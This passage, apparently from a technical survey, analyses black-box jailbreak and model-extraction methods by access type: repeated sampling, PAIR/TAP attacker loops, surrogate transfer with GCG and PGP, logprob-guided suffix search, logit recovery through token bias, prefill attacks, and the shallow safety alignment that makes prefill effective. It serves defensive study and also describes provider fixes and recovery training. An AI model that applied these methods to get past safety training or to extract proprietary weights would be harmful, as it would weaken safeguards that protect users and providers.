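Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent $b$ is not constant. In his model, each request has its own barrier to success, and the number of attempts needed to break the request grows exponentially with that barrier. If the barriers follow a bell curve, the share of unbroken requests falls faster with more attempts than any fixed exponent allows, which would explain why the earlier forecasts were too low. He tested the model with up to 10,000 attempts per request on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the results from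 two automated judges were consistent with it. Most of his runs, however, added noise to the target model's internal representation of the prompt, which requires the weights. He reports that his model's structure also holds for character changes like those in Best-of-N, but this evidence for text-only attackers comes from a minority of the runs.

Random variants can also come from a language model. Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, write random endings for each harmful request. Across six models, including Vicuna and Llama 2, the attack succeeded on 33% of requests with one ending, 60% with ten and 79% with 100. Their theory ranks endings by how likely each one is to make the target produce a harmful reply. A text-only attacker can't read that probability, but the attack only has to check whether any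 reply was harmful.

*Judges matter more as attempts increase.* Each extra reply gives an inaccurate judge another chance to count a failure as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. None had succeeded on a single attempt. After 100 attempts, a judge that only checked for the absence of standard refusal phrases counted all 50 as broken, while a language model following a stricter scoring guide counted 25. Some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. The second figure is more believable, although nobody has measured either judge's accuracy.

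### Attacker models that revise prompts

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) automates the human method. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) describes a loop with four steps:

1. An attacker model writes a prompt.
2. The target replies.
3. A judge scores the prompt and reply.
4. If the attempt failed, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the score, and writes a new prompt.

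The attacker needs only text access to the target and can use a commercial model as the attacker model. The loop gets much more from each query than Best-of-N does, because the attacker model can respond to the reasons given in a refusal. The loop loses most of that advantage if the service replaces every refusal with the same standard notice.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends the loop by having the attacker model write several revisions at each stage. An evaluator model discards the weak ones, and the attacker model then writes several revisions of each one that remains. In Luo and Han's tests, TAP with 80 queries succeeded on 36% of requests to GPT-4o and 17% to Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 11% and 9% for plain repetition. On Vicuna, an open model with weak safeguards, TAP succeeded less often than plain repetition (75% versus 98%). Rewriting a request can make it less direct,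 and a model that often complies anyway may give a less harmful answer to the rewritten version.

PAIR's results depend heavily on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* allowed PAIR up to nine replies per request from Llama 2 7B. The success rate was 88% under the refusal-phrase judge, 60% under a trained classifier, and 8% under the stricter language-model judge. *One Leak Away* reports 4% for PAIR on the same model, using the HarmBench classifier. Its test set and settings were different, but the two low figures suggest that most of the 88% were replies that didn't refuse but were of little use to an attacker.

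### Transfer from a surrogate

An attacker can develop a transfer attack on a surrogate model without access to the target. The surrogate can provide the scores that the target doesn't return, and the search can use gradients if the attacker has the surrogate's weights. If the target allows a few queries, the attacker can prepare several prompts and test which one works.

A prompt tuned to one model may fail on another. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses gradients to find a string of tokens that makes a model more likely to comply. In Luo and Han's tests, GCG strings from a surrogate model succeeded within 15 queries on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5, but on only 15% to GPT-4o and 2% to Claude Sonnet 4. Simply repeating the request to Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded more often, at 5%.

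Success depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. *One Leak Away* tests a version of GCG that searches on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B together. The strings it found succeeded 40.2% of the time on models fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B, but 1.4% on models fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B. An attacker who knows which model the target came from can choose a much better surrogate.

### Knowing the base model

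*One Leak Away*, from December 2025, examines an attacker who has the weights of a public model and knows that a company fine-tuned its private model from it, but has not seen the company's training data or any reply from the private model. This attacker's capability profile differs from the standard text-only profile only in prior knowledge. The company can't revoke the attacker's access to the public model, because someone else released it.

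The researchers fine-tuned copies of the base model on other tasks to serve as surrogates. They used GCG to find prompts that jailbroke the base model, then checked which of these also worked on the fine-tuned copies. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from the base model's activations whether a prompt would survive fine-tuning. For models based on Llama 2 7B, the classifier was right at least about 75% of the time when it used activations from roughly the 15th layer onwards, even for a fine-tuned model it had not seen.

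The Probe-Guided Projection (PGP) attack uses a classifier to search for prompts whose activations in the base model indicate both a successful jailbreak and a good chance that the jailbreak will still work after fine-tuning. Earlier transfer attacks mostly optimised for success on the surrogate and relied on that success carrying over to the target.

**Results.** The researchers tested eight base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and five fine-tuned versions of each: two for general instructions, two for coding and one for mathematics. When attacking one version, PGP used the other four as surrogates. The tests used 100 requests from AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests, and the HarmBench classifier as judge. An attack counted as a success only if the prompt worked on both the source model and the target. For each of three base models, the table gives the average success rate,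 in per cent, over its five fine-tuned versions.

| Attack | Weights the attacker uses | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN persona | None | 0.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| GCG | Base model | 24.4 | 12.4 | 17.2 |
| PGP | Base model | 69.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 |
| GCG | Target | 47.4 | 34.8 | 43.8 |
| AutoDAN | Target | 15.8 | 47.0 | 100.0 |

Across all eight base models, PGP's average success rate was between 62.6% and 89.0%. It often beat GCG and AutoDAN, a genetic search, even when those attacks had the target's weights. The target's weights are still useful, since an attacker who had them could run PGP on the target directly. PGP succeeded on 82% to 100% of the AdvBench requests when run against the base models themselves.

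They also measured how much queries helped. On the models derived from Llama 2 7B, PGP scored between 66% and 78% without queries, and between 75% and 85% when it could train its classifier on the target's replies. On the same targets, PAIR scored 0% and TAP between 3% and 5%. Knowing the base model therefore seems to have helped far more than querying the target. This comparison may exaggerate the gap, though, because TAP reached 34% on Llama 2 with 80 queries in Luo and Han's tests, which used different requests.

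Using the exact base model mattered less to PGP than the paper's framing suggests. The right base model usually gave the best results, but prompts built on the wrong one still often succeeded more than 60% of the time. Prompts built on Llama 2 13B did worse, averaging about 37% success on other model families.

Attackers can often find out which base model a company used. Some companies announce it, and *One Leak Away* cites research that identified a model's source with over 90% accuracy from queries alone. An attacker can use a few queries to identify the base model, then prepare the attack without sending more queries.

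The researchers tested PGP only on targets they made themselves, mostly with a single pass over a public dataset, and did not attack a commercial service. A company that trains its model for longer may move it further from the base, although more passes and different learning rates made little difference in a test on Llama 2 7B. Additional training on human preferences lowered PGP's success rate somewhat, to between 54% and 76% across the eight base models.

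The surrogates and targets also came from the same pool of five tasks, so a coding target usually had another coding model among its surrogates. This probably did not inflate the results much. The mathematics models had no closely related model in the pool, yet the one based on Llama 2 7B was as vulnerable as the average.

The evidence is weakest for large models. On models with 70 billion parameters, PGP succeeded 52% to 64% of the time, but the researchers fine-tuned these models only with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains small added components and leaves the original weights frozen. The paper acknowledges that full fine-tuning at this size might give different results.

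Two annotators also read 50 of the successful replies from one target. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37 and only vague or incomplete content in the other 13. If that proportion is typical, a stricter judge would lower that target's success rate from 69% to about 51%.

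## Log-probability and logit access

An attacker who sees only text and needs a score has to get it from a surrogate model or estimate it from many replies. Some interfaces return log-probabilities (logprobs) for a few likely tokens, which give the attacker a score from the target itself. The attacker can use these to guide a search and, combined with other settings, to recover parts of the model that the developer keeps private.

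### From logits to logprobs

A token's logprob is its logit $z_i$ minus $\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the same for every token. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to about 11.11, whose logarithm is about 2.41. The logprobs are therefore about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which correspond to probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

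Adding 5 to every logit gives 7, 6 and 5. The correction also rises by 5, so the logprobs stay the same. This holds for any constant $c$:

$$(z_i + c) - \log\sum_j e^{z_j + c} = z_i - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Someone who can see the logprob of every token can calculate the difference between any two logits, but not their overall level. That level doesn't affect the probabilities, so an attacker who only wants to change what the model writes doesn't need to know it. It matters mainly for copying the model's weights.

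### What a top-k list leaves out

Commercial interfaces usually return logprobs for only the $k$ most likely tokens. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) gives 5 and 20 as typical values of $k$. Such a list gives the exact differences between the listed tokens' logprobs but only limits the possible values for the other tokens. Suppose that five listed tokens have a total probability of 98% and the least likely of them has 1%. The hidden tokens then share the remaining 2%, and each could have almost any probability from zero up to a maximum of 1%. The uncertainty would be greater if the interface returned relative scores instead of true logprobs, because the attacker would not know how much probability the hidden tokens share.

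How much this matters depends on which tokens the attacker needs. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tests a diagnostic that relies on the scores of many words typical of refusal or compliance. In a simulation on Llama 3.1 8B, with 60 samples for each of three attacks, the 20 most likely tokens included only 2–3% of the refusal tokens and 1.5–2.6% of the compliance tokens. The diagnostic therefore needs all the logits, or at least the logprobs of those refusal and compliance tokens.

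An attacker who tracks the log-probability of a single token needs far less. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) report in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that the top-20 limit did not seriously hinder their attack on OpenAI's models, because they could often word the prompt so that the token they wanted appeared on the list.

### Recovering hidden scores with token bias

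Reading scores and controlling decoding are separate permissions, but an attacker with both can recover scores that the interface does not list.

The attacker adds a bias $b$ to a hidden token's logit, large enough to bring the token onto the list, and reads its new probability $p_b$. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, use this correction to recover the original probability:

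$$p = \frac{p_b}{e^{b}(1-p_b)+p_b}$$

In the three-token example, suppose the interface lists only the top token. Adding 3 to the last token's logit changes the logits to 2, 1 and 3, and the interface returns a probability of about 66.5% for that token. The formula converts this back to the token's original probability of 9%.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, avoid the correction by comparing each token with a reference token $R$ that is already on the list. If $y_R$ and $y_i$ are the logprobs the attacker reads after adding the bias to token $i$, then

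$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + b$$

The paper has a minus sign before the bias, but its definitions require a plus. In the example, the reference token's logprob is now −1.41 and the boosted token's is −0.41. The difference is −1, and adding the bias of 3 gives 2, which matches the gap between the original logits. A top-5 list holds the reference and four other tokens, so with a vocabulary of 100,000, the attacker needs about 25,000 queries to recover every relative logit for one prompt.

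Carlini and colleagues also tested tighter restrictions. In one case, the interface returned only the top token's logprob and accepted only a bias of 0 or −1. Lowering a hidden token's logit by 1 takes some probability away from it, and the top token gains a share. In the example, the top token's logprob rises from −0.41 to −0.35. If $y$ and $y'$ are its values before and after, the hidden token's probability is

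$$p = \frac{1-e^{\,y-y'}}{1-1/e}$$

An attacker without logprobs can still use the search described earlier to find the smallest bias that makes a token the most likely. The table compares the efficiency and accuracy of four methods. The last column is the average number of bits on which the true and recovered logits agreed.

| What the interface returns | Bias the attacker can set | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
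|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | Any value | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top logprob | 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Chosen token only, best method | Any value | 3.7 | 18.0 |
| Chosen token only, simple binary search | Any value | 10.0 | 7.2 |

When an API withheld logprobs but still accepted logit biases, the attacker needed about 15 times as many queries per logit but could still recover the logits quite precisely. If the API doesn't accept biases, an attacker who can read logprobs sees them only for tokens the model already considers likely.

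Papers sometimes describe an attack as using only logprobs when it also requires some control over decoding. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 75.2% success rate on AdvBench requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 52.8% for GCG, and describes its attack as relying solely on top-$k$ logprobs. However, the method applies a "steering signal" while the model generates its reply. Reading a logprob does not change the next token, so the attacker also needs a way to influence decoding, such as a token bias or permission to continue the reply from a token of their choice.

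### Rounding and the missing constant

The overall level of the logits can also leak. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) recovers it by exploiting how computers round numbers. A standard 32-bit format can represent only certain values, and the spacing between them doubles at each power of two, so values just above 32 are twice as far apart as values just below it.

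The logit pairs (30, 28) and (29.875, 27.875) differ only by a constant, so they give identical probabilities. The attacker adds biases that bring both tokens close to 32 and put the second very slightly ahead. For the first pair, the sums reach 32, where the floating-point spacing is too coarse to preserve the lead, so the tokens tie. For the second pair, the sums stay just below 32 and the lead survives. If the software breaks ties in favour of the first token, the two pairs produce different tokens, and the attacker learns something about the logits' level from the text alone.

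Chen and Gong prove that an attacker can recover two logits exactly in at most 52 queries. The proof assumes that scores stay the same between queries, the software always picks the highest score, and the attacker knows roughly the range of the logits. The method recovered the logits for all 128 test prompts on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, in each of three common programs for running language models. Chen and Gong did not test a commercial service, where scores are often less stable.

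A simple fix is to subtract the largest logit from every logit before adding the biases. In one test, the unprotected software chose different tokens in 2,578 of 38,968 comparisons between logits that differed only by a constant. Subtracting the largest logit first removed all of these differences. In a separate test with 9,216 random biases, it changed none of the choices.

### How a score guides a search

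Logprobs let an attacker find and keep improvements to a prompt that are too small to notice in the model's text. Suppose the first word of a compliant reply has a logprob of −15, or a probability of about one in three million. A change to the prompt's wording that raises the logprob by 0.05 makes the word about 5% more likely. The attacker can see this after a single query if the API returns the word's logprob. About 300 such improvements would raise the logprob to nearly 0, and the model would then almost always begin its reply with that word.

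Andriushchenko and colleagues built an attack on this principle. They placed each harmful request in a hand-written template and added a 25-token suffix. At each step, the attack randomly changed a few neighbouring tokens in the suffix and kept the change if the logprob of a compliant first word went up. It ran for up to 10,000 steps, with up to ten restarts, and needed no gradients. For difficult requests, they used a method they call self-transfer, starting with a suffix that had already worked on an easier request to the same model.

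They tested the attack on 50 AdvBench requests and counted a reply as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the maximum score. These are some of the success rates in per cent. A dash means the main results don't include that combination.

| Model | Template only | Template and random search | With self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 7B | 20 | 84 | 100 |
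| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | – | 96 |
| GPT-4o, custom template | 72 | – | 100 |
| R2D2 | 8 | – | 12 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 and 2024. They also don't show how much the score helped, since the random search made thousands of attempts, and extra attempts alone can raise a success rate.

A log-probability score helps an attacker improve a promising prompt, but it may not lead from a poor prompt to a good one. On R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, random search and self-transfer barely improved on the standard template. A different template, which included an example of a harmful answer, succeeded on 90% of requests by itself and on all 50 with random search.

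Andriushchenko and colleagues also used logprobs before the search began. They wrote the rules in their template one at a time, checking the first word's logprob on GPT-3.5 Turbo to see which rules helped. The finished template succeeded on every request to that model without any search. An attacker with only text access can reuse the template, although developing it required logprobs.

Suffixes optimised on GPT-4 also worked on some Claude models, although Anthropic returned no logprobs. Success rates were 98% on Claude 3 Haiku and 100% on Claude 3 Sonnet, but 0% on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 2.1. Withholding logprobs prevented direct search on these models but did not stop attackers from using another provider's scores.

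Noise limits how small an improvement an attacker can detect. When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent the same query to GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 times, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed, the top token's logprob ranged from roughly −0.66 to −0.54. An apparent gain of 0.05 from one query could therefore be chance. The search still worked well, but the noise made it less efficient.

Logprobs also help attacks that alter images shown to vision-language models. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025), they substantially increased success rates on every model tested. The attack with logprobs succeeded 87.7% of the time on GPT-4o mini, and 98.2% when it started from an image developed on another model. Attacks that aimed for a specific wrong output worked on the Qwen and Llama models only when the attacker had logprobs. These results are better evidence for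 the value of logprobs than a comparison between a template and a long search.

### Forcing an exact string

Hayase and colleagues wanted the target to produce an exact string, such as a malicious command to a connected tool. This is harder than a jailbreak, where a reply only has to comply. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), adapts GCG, which needs the model's weights only to compute the gradients it uses to shortlist promising token changes at each step. GCG then runs the model on the shortlist and keeps the best change.

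GCQ instead uses a surrogate model to choose which prompts to send to the target. In the main experiment, Mistral 7B scored 8,192 candidate prompts at each step, and the attack sent the best 32 to the target, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. It kept a pool of the 128 best prompts found so far. The score was the total logprob of the wanted string, which Hayase and colleagues had to compute one token at a time. They added the first part of the string to the prompt, used a logit bias to move the next token into the top-5 list, and corrected its logprob for the bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct continues whatever text it receives, but a chat model would need a prefill for this step.

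Scoring a 20-token string this way could take 20 requests for each candidate prompt. The attack cut the cost by about 30% by abandoning a candidate as soon as its score fell below the worst in the pool. It also rarely had to search for the right bias. Each candidate differed from its parent by only one token, so the attack could usually estimate the bias from the parent's probability, and its first guess worked more than 99% of the time.

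With a limit of 10 cents per string, GCQ produced exact copies of 79.6% of 574 harmful strings. Raising the limit to 20 cents increased this to 86.0%, and the experiment cost \$80 in total. Most failures involved strings longer than the 20-token prompt. Hayase and colleagues retried 39 of these with a 40-token prompt and a limit of \$2, and all 39 succeeded at an average cost of 41 cents.

Direct feedback from the target made the attack much more effective. On Vicuna 7B, prompts that GCG had optimised on Vicuna 13B never produced the exact string, while GCQ succeeded 38.8% of the time with the same surrogate. Hayase and colleagues also tested a version with neither a surrogate nor gradients. It tried random token changes, concentrating on the most promising position in the suffix, and still outperformed the original GCG by about 30% for the same number of queries. Scoring each candidate seems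 to account for much of GCG's success.

These results depend heavily on the starting prompt, though. The attack began with a prompt that repeated the wanted string as many times as would fit, and for 28% of the strings this prompt was enough because the model continued the repetition. When Hayase and colleagues used random starting prompts for the first 20 strings, only two attempts succeeded. The attacker also has to know the string in advance, so the attack cannot extract harmful information the attacker doesn't already have.

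### Recovering part of the model

Logprobs can also expose the model itself. A language model's last layer turns a list of $h$ numbers, called the hidden state, into one logit for each token. The number $h$ is the model's width, which many developers keep secret. If $g(p)$ is the hidden state for prompt $p$ and $W$ is the last layer's weight matrix, the logits are

$$z(p) = W\,g(p)$$

$W$ has one row for each token and $h$ columns. Every logit vector is a weighted sum of those columns, so all the vectors lie in a space of at most $h$ dimensions, even if each one contains 100,000 numbers. For example, if a model had a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, its logit vectors would be points in three-dimensional space that all lie on one plane.

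Carlini and colleagues used this fact to measure a model's width, $h$. The attacker sends more than $h$ random prompts, collects the logit vectors and stacks them in a matrix. Its rank (the number of independent directions) cannot exceed $h$, and with enough prompts it almost always equals $h$. Relative logits work too, because subtracting a reference token's logit does not raise the rank above $h$.

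Rounding errors add small amounts of variation in every direction, so the attacker must look for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the vectors vary in each direction. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, there was no sharp drop with 1,024 or 1,536 prompts. With more than 2,048 prompts, the number of large singular values stopped growing at 2,048. On GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of the model's width of 768, because the model's outputs use only 757 dimensions.

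The attacker can find the width using scores for slightly more than $h$ tokens instead of the full vocabulary. For a model with a width of 2,048, the attacker needs about 4.2 million scores, or just over a million queries at four scores each. With scores for the whole vocabulary, the same calculation also recovers $W$, except that an unknown $h \times h$ matrix has mixed its columns.

Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish two.

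| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | \$1 | \$4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | \$2 | \$12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | \$2 | \$12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | \$200 | \$2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | \$800 | \$8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same weakness independently. They estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than \$1,000.

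Neither attack steals a whole model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer and no obvious way to extend the method to the layers below. But Finlayson and colleagues show that a single full output can identify which model produced it, which could help an attacker choose a surrogate for other attacks. The outputs can also reveal some kinds of model updates.

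### How providers responded

OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues reported the attack. Hayase and colleagues report that OpenAI's token bias stopped affecting the returned logprobs in March 2024. An attacker could no longer boost a hidden token into the returned list and read its score, so the cheapest versions of extraction and GCQ stopped working. As of May 2024, an attacker could still find the scores by binary search, but at much greater cost.

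OpenAI had made a similar change around September 2023, when it stopped returning logprobs for tokens in the prompt. Until then, an attacker could put a string in the prompt and read the logprob of every token in one request. Both changes blocked a combination of features but left each feature available separately. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of restriction because their attack was ten times cheaper when it could use biases and logprobs together.

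Other defences would be more disruptive for legitimate users. Removing token bias would break software that uses it to control reply formats. Carlini and colleagues suggest a provider could instead let customers block chosen tokens, which would meet some of the same needs. Adding noise to the logits would also hinder the attack, but it could make the model less useful.

### Which interfaces return logprobs

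OpenAI's September 2026 documentation still lists logprobs as an optional output of its Responses interface, the one it offers developers for generating replies. *TASO* (2025) gives the maximum as 20 tokens at each position. Whether a customer actually receives logprobs depends on the model and the settings, as several tests on OpenAI's developer forum show:

- In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer confirms that a request for 20 logprobs works with gpt-4.1-nano.
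- A developer who posted *GPT-5.1/5.2* in January 2026 received logprobs from both models with reasoning switched off. When the developer also required replies in a fixed data format, the list came back empty.
- Another developer's list in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted a token bias but did not return logprobs.

These are individual tests, and OpenAI can change its interface at any time. They still show that a profile should name the exact model and settings, since "OpenAI's API" covers several different sets of permissions. The need to switch off reasoning also matters for attacks, because a suffix optimised with reasoning off might not work once the model reasons before replying.

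Anthropic returned no logprobs for the Claude models that Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked. Google's PaLM-2 interface was vulnerable to extraction before Google changed it in response to Carlini and colleagues. These observations are about two years old, and either company may offer different access now.

### Measuring the leak in bits

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a common measure of how much text, logprobs and visible reasoning help an attacker. They call everything the attacker sees in one query $Z$ and the property the attacker wants to learn $T$. In a jailbreak, $T$ is whether the attack succeeded. The mutual information $I(Z;T)$ is the average number of bits of uncertainty about $T$ that one observation removes. Kaneko and Baldwin claim that an attacker who accepts an error rate of $\varepsilon$ needs at least this many queries:

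$$N \geq \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

A simple case shows that this is wrong. Suppose $T$ is equally likely to be yes or no, and one query always reveals the answer. That query leaks one bit and leaves the attacker no chance of error, yet the formula requires $\log_2(1000)$, or about ten, queries for an error rate of 0.001.

The mistake is in the proof. It begins with Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates an error rate to the information available, but then drops $H(T)$, the attacker's initial uncertainty about $T$. For a yes-or-no property, keeping that term gives

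$$N \geq \frac{H(T)-h(\varepsilon)}{I_{\max}}, \qquad h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

Here, $I_{\max}$ is the most that any single query can leak. In the example, the result is about 0.99, so one query is enough.

Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a bound for a property with $K$ equally likely values:

$$N \geq \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K-1}{I(Z;T)}$$

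With $K = 2$, the numerator is negative, so this bound is uninformative for a yes-or-no property. At an error rate of 0.001, it supports the original formula only when $K$ is above about 2,000. A hidden system prompt could easily have that many possible values, but in their experiments Kaneko and Baldwin measured information about whether an attack succeeded, which has only two possible values.

Their definition causes another problem for jailbreaks. They compute $T$ from the model's reply, which the attacker sees in every setting, so logprobs cannot add any information about $T$. The measured values can still differ because Kaneko and Baldwin estimated them with a trained neural network, which may predict success more easily when its input includes the logprobs. The estimates could be a useful measure of how readable the signal is, but they are probably not the quantity in the formula.

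### The measured trend

The query counts do not depend on the theorem. Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models: GPT-4o mini (labelled "GPT-4" in the results), DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. They compared four disclosure settings: the reply alone, with logits, with visible reasoning, and with both. In the attacks, they tried to jailbreak the models, extract system prompts or recover text that they had made the models forget.

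Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the reply, about a hundred when they also saw logits, and a few dozen when they saw the full reasoning. For attacks that used feedback to choose the next prompt, the number of queries was close to inversely proportional to the estimated leak. The seven models' average slopes were between −0.97 and −1.03 on a logarithmic plot, where an exact inverse relationship has a slope of −1. For attacks that only paraphrased the request, the slopes ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, because those attacks did not use the extra signals.

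Kaneko and Baldwin write that none of the seven feedback-based slopes differed significantly from −1, but their table lists a $p$-value of 0.039 for one DeepSeek-R1 task. With three tasks on each of seven models, one such result is unsurprising.

The broad trend is believable and fits the other evidence that scores make a search more efficient. The exact counts are less reliable. The attacks stopped after 2,000 queries, so the figure of about a thousand for text alone could be too low if many runs reached the limit. A jailbreak counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply as harmful in any category, which doesn't show that the reply would help an attacker.

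One of the feedback-based attacks is labelled GCG, but the original GCG could not have run on GPT-4o mini because OpenAI does not release the model's weights. The appendix describes a different search that uses no gradients. It moves through the suffix one position at a time, tests candidate tokens, and keeps the one that most increases the likelihood of words typical of acceptance relative to words typical of refusal. The search used the likelihoods returned by the target when the setting included logits, and otherwise estimated them by sampling replies. Its access requirements are therefore closer to those of Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search than to those of the original GCG.

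Even this version is hard to reconcile with the query limit. According to the appendix, the search tests "every candidate token" at each position. If it used one query for each token in a full vocabulary of tens of thousands, it would reach 2,000 queries before settling the first position. It must have used a much shorter list, but the appendix doesn't give the length. On GPT-4o mini, the search would also have had at most 20 logprobs at each position, and the simulation in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* suggests that a list that short would omit most of the acceptance and refusal words.

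## Prefill access

An attacker with prefill access can directly begin the model's response with a compliant word, whereas an attacker who can read logprobs may use thousands of queries to make such a first word more likely.

### How prefill works

With prefill, the attacker's text goes straight after the marker that opens the assistant turn, and the turn stays open. The model has no separate record of which tokens it generated, so it continues the attacker's words as it would continue its own. If $x$ is the prompt and $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ are the $k$ prefilled tokens, the first token the model generates comes from

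$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x,\ \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

On Claude's developer interface, a customer prefilled Claude's response by ending the list of messages with an unfinished assistant message, as Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explained.

Papers don't always distinguish prefill from a request in the user turn to begin with certain words. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), which trains a model to plan an answer and check its safety before replying, reports that safety performance fell by only 3.68% on average under "prefilling". But the test appended the text to jailbreak prompts, and the paper suggests defending against it by rejecting user queries that contain special tokens. That defence makes sense only if the text was in the user turn, so the result is weak evidence about true prefill.

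Editing an earlier assistant turn isn't prefill either, since the model then starts a new reply and can still refuse from the first word.

*SafeThinker* (2026) classes prefill as a kind of decoding manipulation, alongside other ways of interfering while the model generates. There is little difference for someone running the model on their own computer, since the same program controls both, but on a hosted interface they are separate permissions. A token bias usually applies at every position in the reply, so it can make a word more common but is poorly suited to producing a specific sentence. Prefill fixes an exact sequence, though only at the start. An attacker can get around that limit by stopping a reply partway, changing a word, and sending everything up to that point back as a new prefill, which requires one query per change.

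### Shallow safety alignment

A few words at the start of a reply can matter so much because safety training may act mostly on those words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful reply $h$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

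$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can make a reply very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. Suppose that probability drops to one in a million, while the rest of the reply still has a 90% probability given that token. An attacker with text-only access would need about 1.1 million attempts on average to see the reply, while an attacker who prefills the first token would get it in 90% of attempts.

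Qi and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, comparing each safety-trained chat model with the base model it came from. On 330 harmful instructions, the Llama 2 chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

They then prefilled the replies of the base models, which had received no safety training, with refusals. Without a prefill, GPT-4 judged 68.6% of the Llama base model's replies and 85.4% of the Gemma base model's replies harmful. When the reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figures fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. People rarely write a refusal and then provide what they refused, so a base model given the start of a refusal already continues to refuse. Safety training can therefore produce good results on safety tests by teaching the model little more than to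 begin its reply with a refusal.

Qi and colleagues tested this by taking harmful answers written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and measuring, at each token, how far the chat model's probabilities differed from the base model's. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

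They give two reasons why training would produce this result. First, people who write example replies almost never write one that starts to help and then refuses. Second, in reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that training could penalise.

This also explains why other attacks target the first words of the reply. GCG and the random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues are both designed to make a compliant opening likely, which helps only if the rest of the reply tends to comply too.

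### Training a model to recover

If the problem is that the model was never trained on refusals that follow a harmful opening, an obvious remedy is to add them to its training data. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which a reply begins with part of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. Half the time the harmful part was empty, and otherwise it was 1 to 100 tokens long. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on these examples and mixed in harmless instructions paired with the model's original answers to preserve its normal behaviour.

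The table shows how often prefilling the first tokens of a harmful answer led to harmful output, in per cent.

| Model | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| After recovery training | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

The training also helped against attacks that don't use prefill. GCG's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, which supports the idea that the attacks share a weakness. In a standard comparison of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

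This result is for one small model from 2023, though, and both the training and the test used the opening of a plainly harmful answer as the prefill. An attacker who knew about the training would use a different kind of prefill.

### Fifty open-weight models

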